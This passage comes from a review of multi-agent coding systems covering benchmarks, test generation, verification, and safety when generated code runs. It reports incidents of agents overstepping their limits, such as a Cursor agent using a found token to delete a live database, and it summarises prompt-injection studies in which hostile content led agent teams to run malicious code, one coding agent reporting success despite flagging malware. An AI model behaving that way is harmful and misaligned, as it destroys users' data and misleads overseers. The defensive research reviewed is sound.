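| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Manager and workers | Cost of the team | Time taken by the team |
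|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8 times | 2.5 times |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 times | 1.2 times |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |

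The gains of 14.7 and 25.6 percentage points in the paper's abstract are for MiniMax 2.5, which had the lowest single-agent score on both benchmarks. Working alone, it scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each benchmark, and GLM 4.7's gain on Commit0-Lite could be due to chance.

Although its workers ran in parallel, the team was slower in every case because the manager merged their patches one at a time. It also did much more work, averaging 313 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, compared with 85 for a single agent. Raising the single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps helped little and sometimes lowered the score, so a longer run was no substitute for a team. But the experiment did not compare the team with several single-agent attempts at the same total cost, which would have been fairer.

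Giving each worker its own copy of the project mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers shared one copy and had only instructions not to interfere with each other's work, they scored 56.1% on Commit0-Lite and 55.5% on PaperBench. The PaperBench score was lower than the single agent's. However, PaperBench is weak evidence about whether parts work together, because an incorrect part loses only its own marks and a language model judges the code.

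The manager's choices had a large effect. Two runs on the library minitorch passed 34.3% and 8.7% of the tests, while a single agent passed 17.4%. In the better run, the manager assigned an agent to `autodiff.py`, which much of the library depends on, while in the worse run nobody worked on that file. In terms of the formula for parts and joins, a manager can make the joins more likely to fit, but the result then depends more on how well the manager divides the work.

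Adding workers could also lead the manager to divide the work badly. On the library simpy, the pass rate fell from 92.1% with four workers to 44.3% with eight, because the manager gave functions in the same file to different workers. These are single runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance. On eight of the libraries, having the manager review each round of work raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2% but increased the running time from 37 minutes to 61.

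### What the planner needs to know

On Commit0-Lite, the manager starts with a project that people have already divided into files and functions. The names and inputs of most functions are fixed, the import statements show which files depend on which, and the tests specify what the combined program must do. This removes much of the difficulty of splitting the task.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents using newer models build whole programs without a code skeleton or access to the tests. On randomly chosen tasks, letting a main agent delegate work raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

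The gain was larger on hard tasks, but part of it came from extra checking. In one task, the agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original to see how it behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. With one added instruction, to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code, it reached 75% alone. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only two points.

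A plan also has to leave time for combining the parts. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences, in 40 minutes. The main agent spent 17.5 minutes writing the common code, then had 20 subagents write 22 commands. It gave them a shared interface and specific files. But it waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours, and never reached the planned integration and testing. The program built but lacked some commands, and it passed 92 of 440 tests.

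If a project has no structure yet, an agent can draft one. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, had a language model write a blueprint listing each file's functions, their inputs and the other files it uses. Their system, Co-Coder, then divides the files among agents by trying to minimise

T = W + αC

W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must happen in order, and C is the total strength of the links between files that belong to different agents. The weight α sets how much C counts relative to W. More groups usually shorten the chain but cut more links.

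Yang and colleagues tested this on 18 Python projects, using gpt-5-mini for every arrangement:

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Time | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 46 minutes | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 minutes | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 16.3% | 11 minutes | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 minutes | $0.67 |

All four arrangements used the same blueprint, so an agreed list of functions and inputs was not enough to make the parts fit. Co-Coder kept linked files together and started each file only after the files it relied on were finished, so agents could read the real code. The experiment does not separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of the ordering. When almost every file depends on every other, Co-Coder forms a single group and the work becomes sequential.

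*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) examines how much detail agents need when they write parts of the same program separately. Two agents each wrote half the functions of a Python class, a set of functions that share data. One was told to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, and neither saw the code that set up the shared data. The combined halves passed 58.2% of the tests when the agents had full descriptions of the functions, and 24.6% when they had only the function names and inputs. A single agent, which did see the set-up code, passed 88.6% and 55.8% under the same two conditions. The opposing instructions made a clash more likely than usual, but the experiment shows that an interface can be precise enough for the computer and still let agents make incompatible choices.

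Chacón Sartori then asked a third agent to merge two halves of a class that had been written from bare names. The merged class passed 52.7% of the tests when the third agent also had only the names, and giving it a report of the conflicts did not change this. When it had the full description, the merged class passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent's. However, the third agent could have used the description to rewrite the class, in which case dividing the work contributed little.

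Neither a list of scopes nor a blueprint would necessarily prevent the error in the price example. `bulk_update` does not call anything in A's patch, so a planner looking for one function that uses another would find no dependency. The functions would also have the correct names and inputs. To foresee the problem, the planner would have to work out that A's cache needs clearing after every price change, which means designing part of the cache before assigning it. It could avoid this by giving one agent all the code that changes prices, or by letting B start from A's finished patch. Both options put the relevant knowledge in one agent's history, but they allow less work to be done in parallel.

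## Experiments on checking generated programs

If a planner misses a hidden rule, such as the need to clear a cached price, the checking stage is the last chance to catch the error before the program runs. A verifier can check a program at four levels, and passing one level does not guarantee passing the next.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for the shop's program |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | It does not stop with an error on this input | Pass: it prints €2,470.00 |
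| Each part passes its own tests | It gives the answers the tests' author expected, on inputs the author chose | Pass for both parts |
| The combination passes joint tests | The parts fit together in the cases tested | Fail, if the test expects €24.70 |
| The user accepts the result | The program does what the user wanted | Unknown until someone asks the shopkeeper |

ChatDev's chess program compiled but was unusable, and ParallACT's agents often wrote patches that passed their own tests but failed when merged. Even a program that passes a good test of its combined parts may not do what its user wants. A shopkeeper, for example, may want refunds subtracted from the takings but not mention this in the request.

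A joint test also helps only if its expected answer is right. Suppose the orchestrator finds that the shop's project has no joint test and asks agent B to write one. B treats the till's exported amounts as euros, although they are in cents. It adds up 1250, 800 and 420 from A's sample file and writes a test that expects €2,470.00, which the program passes. If another agent later converts the cents to euros, this test will fail, and an agent told to make every test pass may undo the repair. A tester who calculated the expected total from the prices at the till would have found the mistake.

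### Tests written after the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten solutions to every problem in three sets of Python exercises. From the wrong solutions, the researchers removed those that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, then chose the hardest remaining fault for each problem. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

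Tests written from the description detected 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. Models that received both the description and the code detected only about two percentage points more of the faults than models that received the code alone.

A test detects a fault only if its input triggers the fault and its expected answer is correct. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than tests written with the code in view, but they detected more. This suggests that the tests written with the code in view often triggered faults but had the wrong output as the expected answer. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 question its first draft, it wrote 78% more tests but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone.

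Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers chose the faults for being hard to find, and most of the models were small, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. Starting a new conversation removes the faulty code from the model's context, but the model may still misinterpret the task in the same way or overlook the same unusual case.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) found a similar effect with real bugs. They had 11 models write tests for 318 functions from Java projects, working from either the faulty version of a function or the version developers had fixed. One faulty function for comparing text wrongly treats "abc" as different from the same letters stored in another type of object. A model that read it wrote a test requiring the two to be different.

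When the models read faulty code, 3.84% of their tests confirmed the bug and 2.98% exposed it. When they read the fixed code, 0.46% confirmed the bug and 8.51% exposed it. Models that wrote a larger share of bug-finding tests from fixed code also tended to write a larger share of bug-confirming tests from faulty code, so a more capable tester is not necessarily more reliable when the code it reads is faulty.

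To fix this, the researchers had the model first describe what the function was meant to do, then write tests from that description without the code. On average, this raised the number of functions with a detected bug from 45 to 73. When the code was also in the prompt, the number reached only 52. For a team of agents, this suggests giving the tester the specification but not the program. In the shop, however, the unit was missing from the specification, so the tester would have had to guess or ask.

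### A separate tester

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compares an agent's own tests with those of a separate tester. The builder, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, each from ten written requirements. It also wrote tests for them. A tester that never saw the builder's conversation wrote tests from the requirements, then read the program and added more. Sion and April ran all the tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted error, and repeated the experiment five times.

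| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests that were themselves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| A separate tester, same model | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| A separate tester, GPT-5.5 | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The same-model tester did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one and equally well on the rest. One of the 11 concerned a key that stops the service from charging a customer twice when a payment is retried. The key should be tied to the user, but the faulty version tied it to the login session. The builder's program always handled the key correctly, but the builder's tests never checked it.

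All the builder's programs were correct, so the experiment shows that its tests were incomplete. It does not show whether a separate tester would catch a misreading that both agents share. The weaker result with GPT-5.5 comes from a single pairing, and GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as the other tester.

Sion and April deliberately left five points unclear in one service's requirements. The same-model tester asked about two of them in most runs. The builder, GPT-5.5 and a tester that read the code from the start never did. A tester that begins with the requirements might therefore have asked which unit the shop's file used.

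Few of the tests were wrong, but one wrong test can block a correct program. If each test independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, a set of 100 has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test. In the experiment, requiring every test to pass would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the same-model tester. The researchers first counted 14 such runs because their software ran some tests incorrectly. A builder agent identified this mistake when it refused to change its code.

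The low error rates also depend on recent models and precise requirements. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found that many tests written by older models checked for the wrong behaviour.

### Whether a different model helps

A tester that uses a different model from the builder should catch more errors if the two models make different mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using programs that 12 models had written for 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. For example, two programs that each fail 4 of 20 tests should share 0.8 failures on average.

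Programs from different models shared many failures, though fewer than programs from the same model. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Correlated errors limit both voting and testers that work out their own answer and compare it with the program's.

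Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that had written the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than from the difference between models. Song also lacked the raw output of the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less reliable.

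*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that independence has to be measured for each pair of models, because even separate organisations share blind spots if they use the same model. Separating agents has a similar limit. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) notes that hiding the tests from the agent that writes the code controls what information the agents exchange, but both can still misunderstand the same specification.

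### Complete, partial and missing verifiers

In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify tasks by the kind of verifier available. A complete verifier settles whether an answer is correct. A partial verifier, which they call a pseudo-verifier, is sometimes wrong. Many open-ended tasks have no outside verifier.

In a system called DIANOIA, three agents propose answers. One is told to use few steps, one to doubt every step, and one to try an unusual method. The system runs or checks each answer, and a reviewer explains what worked and what failed. Another agent then combines and repairs the answers in up to three rounds.

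| Benchmark | Verifier | Single agent | Best general-purpose rival team | DIANOIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | Complete | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
| BFCL-SP (function calls) | Complete | 81.8% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Partial | 83.6% | 89.8% | 91.1% |

DIANOIA led the best rival by 6.6 and 3.5 percentage points on the benchmarks with complete verifiers and by 1.3 on the one with a partial verifier. The researchers take this as support for their view that the quality of the verifier limits how much a team can gain. However, the gains over a single agent differed much less, at 8.6, 10.5 and 7.5 points. On MBPP, a rival team designed for programming scored 81.2%, which reduces DIANOIA's lead to 3.4 points. DIANOIA's largest gain over a single agent, from 29.5% to 45.0%, came on VitaBench, a set of long interactive tasks without a deterministic verifier,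 although that test used a larger model. The benchmarks also differ in many ways besides their verifiers.

The reviewers' error rates are more direct evidence. Reviewers misjudged 5.8% of answers when they could see the results of running a program and 17.5% when they relied on the partial verifier.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a single agent answers three times and the verifier picks one answer. With a newer model, this raised scores by 4.8 points on MBPP and 3.2 points on BFCL-SP but lowered the GSM8K score by 0.4 points. With the older model, GSM8K gained the most. The results support the value of a reliable verifier, but they do not show a fixed relationship between the type of verifier and the gain from a team.

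A team writing new software rarely has a complete verifier. MBPP's tests count as complete because a correct program, for that benchmark, is one that passes them. Tests that agents write for a new program are a partial verifier and may miss the same cases the program gets wrong.

### Passing tests and acceptance by maintainers

Tests written by people are incomplete too. A project's maintainers might reject a patch that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, because they also judge whether it solves the right problem and whether others can work with the code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 265 patches that had passed the tests, written by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

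The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches, even after an adjustment for their strictness. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. Some of the models' patches left the bug unfixed or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. However, in a small check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers found an acceptable patch for only 1 of 27 bugs.

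The result does not mean that half of all generated patches are faulty. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to criticism. Newer models may also do better.

Still, an unattended pipeline that merges every patch that passes its tests would have accepted all 265. Any faults in those patches would then be in the code that later agents read, and the experiments with faulty code suggest that those agents may write tests that treat the faulty behavior as correct. Code that works but is hard to understand would also accumulate, because no reviewer would reject it.

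### Proofs checked by machine

A proof can cover every input of a given kind, while a test covers only one. Each step of a formal proof follows fixed rules, so a separate program called a proof checker can verify it. If a language model writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

Proving security properties of software used to require years of expert work. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has now proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a software verification company. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for faults by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of generated inputs.

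РБК-Украина's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into mathematical statements that software libraries would not crash under specified conditions. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, and a proof checker called Rocq verified the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the statement for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

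The proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so they do not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. However, they cover only the stated properties and inputs, under the stated assumptions, for sequential programs on RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux.

Nearly everyone wants a library not to crash, so Claude could take this property from the existing tests without asking what each user needed. But a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. The shop's faulty program would satisfy this property, and also the stronger one that the printed total equals the sum of the numbers in the file. If agent B wrote the specification, it might state that those numbers are euros, and the checker would accept a proof that €2,470.00 is correct. To exclude the error, the property would have to cover both programs and require the printed total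 to equal the sum of the prices entered at the till. This is the joint test that the shop's agents never wrote, extended to every possible day of sales.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the main difficulty. They describe how an Anthropic developer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's programs into formal mathematics, which led to 16 patches for bugs. The translation was a good way to find bugs, but it did not establish that the rest of the program was correct. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

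Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people also mean different things when they call software "formally verified". An agent that receives a program with this label could easily mistake a proof that the program never crashes for a proof that its results are right. To prevent this, the sender would have to state the exact property proved, the inputs it covers and the assumptions behind the proof.

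## Security tests and accidents when generated programs run

An agent can fix a mistake in a program by editing the file. But if the program has already run, it may have deleted files, sent money or changed settings on other machines, and some of these effects are permanent.

Running generated programs can cause harm in three ways. The first is an honest mistake, such as an agent giving the wrong folder name to a program the shop's team wrote to delete old export files. The second is hostile content, such as a web page or a product name in the till, which an agent reads and passes on as if it were a fact or an order. The third is a borrowed component that does something other than what its name or description suggests. No single defence covers all three, since a filter for hostile text, for example, would not catch an honest mistake.

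### Accidents with destructive commands

On 24 April 2026, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that customers lost reservations and that some could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars.

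In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access token (a kind of password for programs) on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway's website let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but its interface for programs deleted data immediately.

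Crane said the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that users would have 48 hours to undo deletions made through the API as well. Both accounts describe a single agent, so the accident is not evidence about teams of agents. The agent made a bad decision, but the token's broad permissions and the lack of an undo period determined how much damage it could do.

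The Decoder, a technology news site, reports another accident, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted a user's entire home directory, the folder that holds personal files, in "a handful" of cases. The model had been trying to temporarily change HOME, the setting programs use to find this folder. The deletions happened when it had full access to the machine and no sandbox. OpenAI called them an honest mistake. The Decoder's article does not mention a team of agents.

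Ordinary requests can lead to accidents. In describing the risks of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that an instruction like "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete data permanently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server. Another was told "cancel my job", chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

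Anthropic distinguishes two causes, overeagerness and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, such as using a password it happened to find. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. The PocketOS agent seems to have been overeager and may also have made an honest mistake.

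### Borrowed packages and skills

Programs often rely on packages, which are code that other people have published. Suppose the shop's team needs a package for formatting currency, and an agent gets its name slightly wrong. If someone has published harmful code under that name, installing the package may run it. The shop's tests could still pass, because the package might format currency correctly while also copying the customer list.

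Many agents can also install skills, which combine instructions for a type of task with programs for carrying it out. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) point out in *When Child Inherits* that a skill's instructions go directly into the agent's prompt. A malicious skill can therefore do harm through text that the model follows as well as code that the computer runs.

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examines how the contents of a skill come to act with the user's authority. The paper counts this as a trust failure unless someone has validated the contents for that action, the user has agreed to that kind of use, or the software that permits the action still has information about where they came from. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, has a setting that automatically trusts the programs in an installed skill. With this setting on, the user's agreement to install a skill also covers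 running every program in it, with no further prompt.

### Why a team adds risk

When a single agent downloads a program and then runs it, its history contains both steps. In a team, one agent may download the program, a second may adapt it and a third may run it. The third agent's history then includes the download only if the second agent mentions it.

The agent that runs a program may also assume that someone has approved it. Anthropic explains that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. For example, if a user asks for a tidier project and the orchestrator decides to delete old branches, the subagent receives only the instruction to delete them.

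Cai and colleagues found that a subagent in OpenClaw receives its parent's conversation history, login details and nearly all of its tools, whatever the subagent's role. A subagent that only has to summarise emails can therefore run commands in a terminal. If its parent has read a hostile instruction, the subagent receives that instruction too and has the tools to carry it out.

Subagents also work from a copy of the history that is fixed when they start. Suppose the shopkeeper asks the team to delete last year's exports, then remembers that the accountant needs the ones from March. A subagent that has already started will not receive the correction. It will also still have any hostile instruction that the parent finds and removes after passing it on. Cai and colleagues demonstrated these weaknesses in a standard OpenClaw installation and confirmed them with models from five more companies,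 which suggests that the fault lies in the framework and not in any one model.

An error can spread without an attacker. Reid and colleagues use the term cascading reliability failure for a mistake that other agents take as input and build on. These agents may not stop the mistake, because similar models share weaknesses and agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. In the shop, a reviewer using the same model as the author might accept the wrong folder name for the same reason the author chose it. The agent that runs the program would then see two approvals based on the same mistake. Central checking was associated with less error amplification in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but it would help here only if the orchestrator examined the folder instead of just counting approvals.

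### Hostile content that led teams to run code

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, March 2025) reported tests of whether a hostile file or web page could get a team of agents to run an attacker's program. The tests used the frameworks CrewAI, MetaGPT and AutoGen, the last with three methods of coordination. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

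In the main test, a user asked the team to look at a web page. The researchers report that the team ran the harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and method of coordination. These averages are only a rough guide, because the rates for individual models ranged from 2% to 100% and, in four of the five set-ups, imply a higher average than the published one, up to 77%. The type of content also mattered. Attacks using a hostile file on the user's own machine succeeded in 58% to 77% of attempts with AutoGen and CrewAI, but in only 3% with MetaGPT.

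The attacks worked through the progress reports that agents send each other. An agent that reads hostile content may include it in its report, which the orchestrator then trusts and acts on. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

For comparison, the researchers also asked teams directly to run harmful code. Teams using GPT-4o never did, those using GPT-4o-mini did in 6% of attempts, and those using the two Gemini models did in about 40%. Teams using the OpenAI models therefore often followed instructions in a web page to run code that they would have refused to run if their own user had asked. Three older methods of planting instructions in content almost never worked.

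However, all these comparisons used teams, and the study did not test whether a single agent given the same content and tools would also run the code. The difference in success rates therefore shows that this kind of attack was more effective than the older ones, but not how much of the danger came from having several agents.

In some individual runs, teams ran harmful programs despite written warnings from their own agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported to the orchestrator that its work had succeeded. The orchestrator then told it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code. The file-reading agent wrote some instead, with a note saying not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

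Security evaluations of agent teams often lack a single-agent comparison. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of agent teams in *SoK* and identified 21 evaluations in which such a comparison would show whether teamwork made an attack worse. Only six included one. They also warn against comparing attack success rates between studies, because some count successful messages, others compromised agents, and others whole runs.

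*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared how models responded to the same harmful request from different sources. All 18 models tested in mid-2025 ran harmful commands when the request came from another agent, 17 did so when it came from a user, and 15 did so when it came from a planted document. The evidence that models follow requests from other agents more readily than those from other sources therefore comes from only three or four models, since the rest ran the commands regardless of the source.

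### Results with newer systems

Extra agents can also protect a team. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, found that a team with a coder, a reviewer and a tester resisted planted code better than a coder alone or a coder with a tester, but wrote code less efficiently. Adding a fourth agent to analyse security reduced the loss of efficiency and made the team more resistant still. However, a more elaborate attack raised the success rate against that agent from 0% to 72%.

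Recent models are much harder to mislead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 hostile scenarios ten times each. With Claude Code's automatic safeguards on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without the safeguards, the average success rate against the company's latest models was 0.09%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

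The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and both programs used a browser connection built for the test instead of their makers' own. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to hostile instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol and significantly less likely to take destructive actions. These results make the rates from March 2025 a poor estimate for today's models. But the tests compared models and safeguards and did not compare teams with single agents, so they do not show how often a current orchestrator would act on a misleading report.

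### Sandboxes

A sandbox helps even when nobody suspects a problem. If the shop's clean-up program runs in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the export folder, a wrong folder name produces an error message and nothing is lost. Reid and colleagues recommend testing teams in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing what the teams can affect. A sandbox is a natural place to start.

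A sandbox can also block useful work, which often needs access to something outside. A sandbox without email would have kept the false takings from reaching the shop's bookkeeper, but it would also have blocked every correct report. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but hard to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. The company gives no figures for the harm prevented or the work involved.

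A sandbox also does not protect the data users put inside it. Triedman and colleagues gave CrewAI teams access to personal information and tested whether hostile content could get the teams to send that information to an attacker. The attacks succeeded in 3% to 65% of attempts, depending on the models and on whether the hostile content was in a local file or on a web page.

### Narrow permissions

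Narrow permissions restrict each agent to the tools and data it needs for its part of the task. A token limited to one project would have kept the PocketOS agent out of the company's other projects, but it would not have stopped the agent if the database belonged to that project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website did not make clear which type of token to choose, and that the easiest option was a token with too much access.

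For teams, Cai and colleagues propose a registry outside the language model. When an agent creates a subagent, the registry records which tools the subagent's role requires, and software blocks calls to any other tool. The parent agent cannot grant permissions it lacks, and nobody can widen the list later. They prove that subagents then stay within their roles, provided every tool call goes through the check. However, a subagent that unexpectedly needs another tool cannot get it.

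Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested fixed rules of this sort in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a team with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. For each attack, such as a forged approval in a document that the team retrieved, they measured separately whether it misled the agent and whether it led to an unauthorised action. The rules could contain an attack even after it had misled an agent, because the executor's permissions did not depend on the other agents' conclusions. Adding a monitoring layer reduced false alarms about hijacked agents from 49% to 7% without weakening this protection.

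Permissions based on command names are much weaker when agents write programs. A user who lets an agent run Python without asking has approved anything a Python program can do, including deleting files. Anthropic found in June 2026 that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Most of these rules allowed either every command or a whole programming language.

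### Records of origin

If each program carries a record of its origin, the agent or software that runs it can treat trusted and untrusted material differently. In the shop, the record might show that agent A wrote the program on the orchestrator's instructions, except for one line, which came from a product name in the till. The software could then refuse to run that line as a command.

According to Yang and colleagues, the main difficulty is that information about origin, purpose and limits of authority tends to get lost as work passes between agents. Even if each handoff is valid by itself, a summary can make a stranger's suggestion look like a colleague's instruction. A digital signature does not solve this, because it can prove which agent sent a summary but not which sentences came from a web page. Some systems label data and check the labels whenever the data moves, but this protects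 only the messages and tools that go through the check.

Repairing the damage also requires records. Removing a hostile file does not remove the programs, memories and permissions that agents have derived from it, so somebody has to find and undo each one. There is little evidence about how well records work in practice. Of 20 evaluations in the review that captured full traces, only one reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which.

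Giving a security check more information about where an agent's data came from can expose the check to hostile text. Claude Code's automatic check does not read the files and web pages that the agent has read, so hostile text in them cannot influence it. But this also means the check cannot determine whether the agent found a job name in a reliable list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this trade-off.

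### Approval before irreversible actions

The simplest form of approval is to ask the user before each risky command, but people stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

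Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews commands before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people examine a few important decisions more closely than a stream of small ones.

The automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. In an earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, most or all of them unnecessarily, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated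 the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

For teams, the check also examines a task when the orchestrator delegates it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. When the subagent returns its work, the check reviews the subagent's actions again but can then only add a warning. Anthropic gives no separate results for these two checks.

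The automatic check seems to make agents only slightly less useful. A wrongly blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task, and Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the check completed about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may differ from other users. The company still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

When an action can be undone, it matters less whether anyone judged it correctly in advance. Railway's 48-hour period protects data from a mistaken deletion whether a person, one agent or a team requested it, though it also keeps unwanted data for that time. Emails and payments are harder to take back. The shop could get similar protection by holding the report email for an hour, so that the shopkeeper could see the figure of €2,470.00 before the bookkeeper did.

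## Reports from large projects and public issue trackers

Developers who use agent teams in their own work often report software problems in public issue trackers, which are online lists of faults and requests. They may also publish accounts of how they ran large projects that succeeded. Both sources mostly omit successful handoffs and abandoned projects, but they cover conditions that the experiments leave out.

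### Faults in the code between agents

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues studied the issue trackers of 21 open-source projects, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They collected 22,848 closed issues from before 16 November 2025. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents working together, and one of the researchers narrowed these to 944 by hand.

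| Kind of issue | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and execution | 22.0% | A chain of agents stops after the first one |
| Memory and state | 14.7% | Some results from parallel agents are missing at the end |
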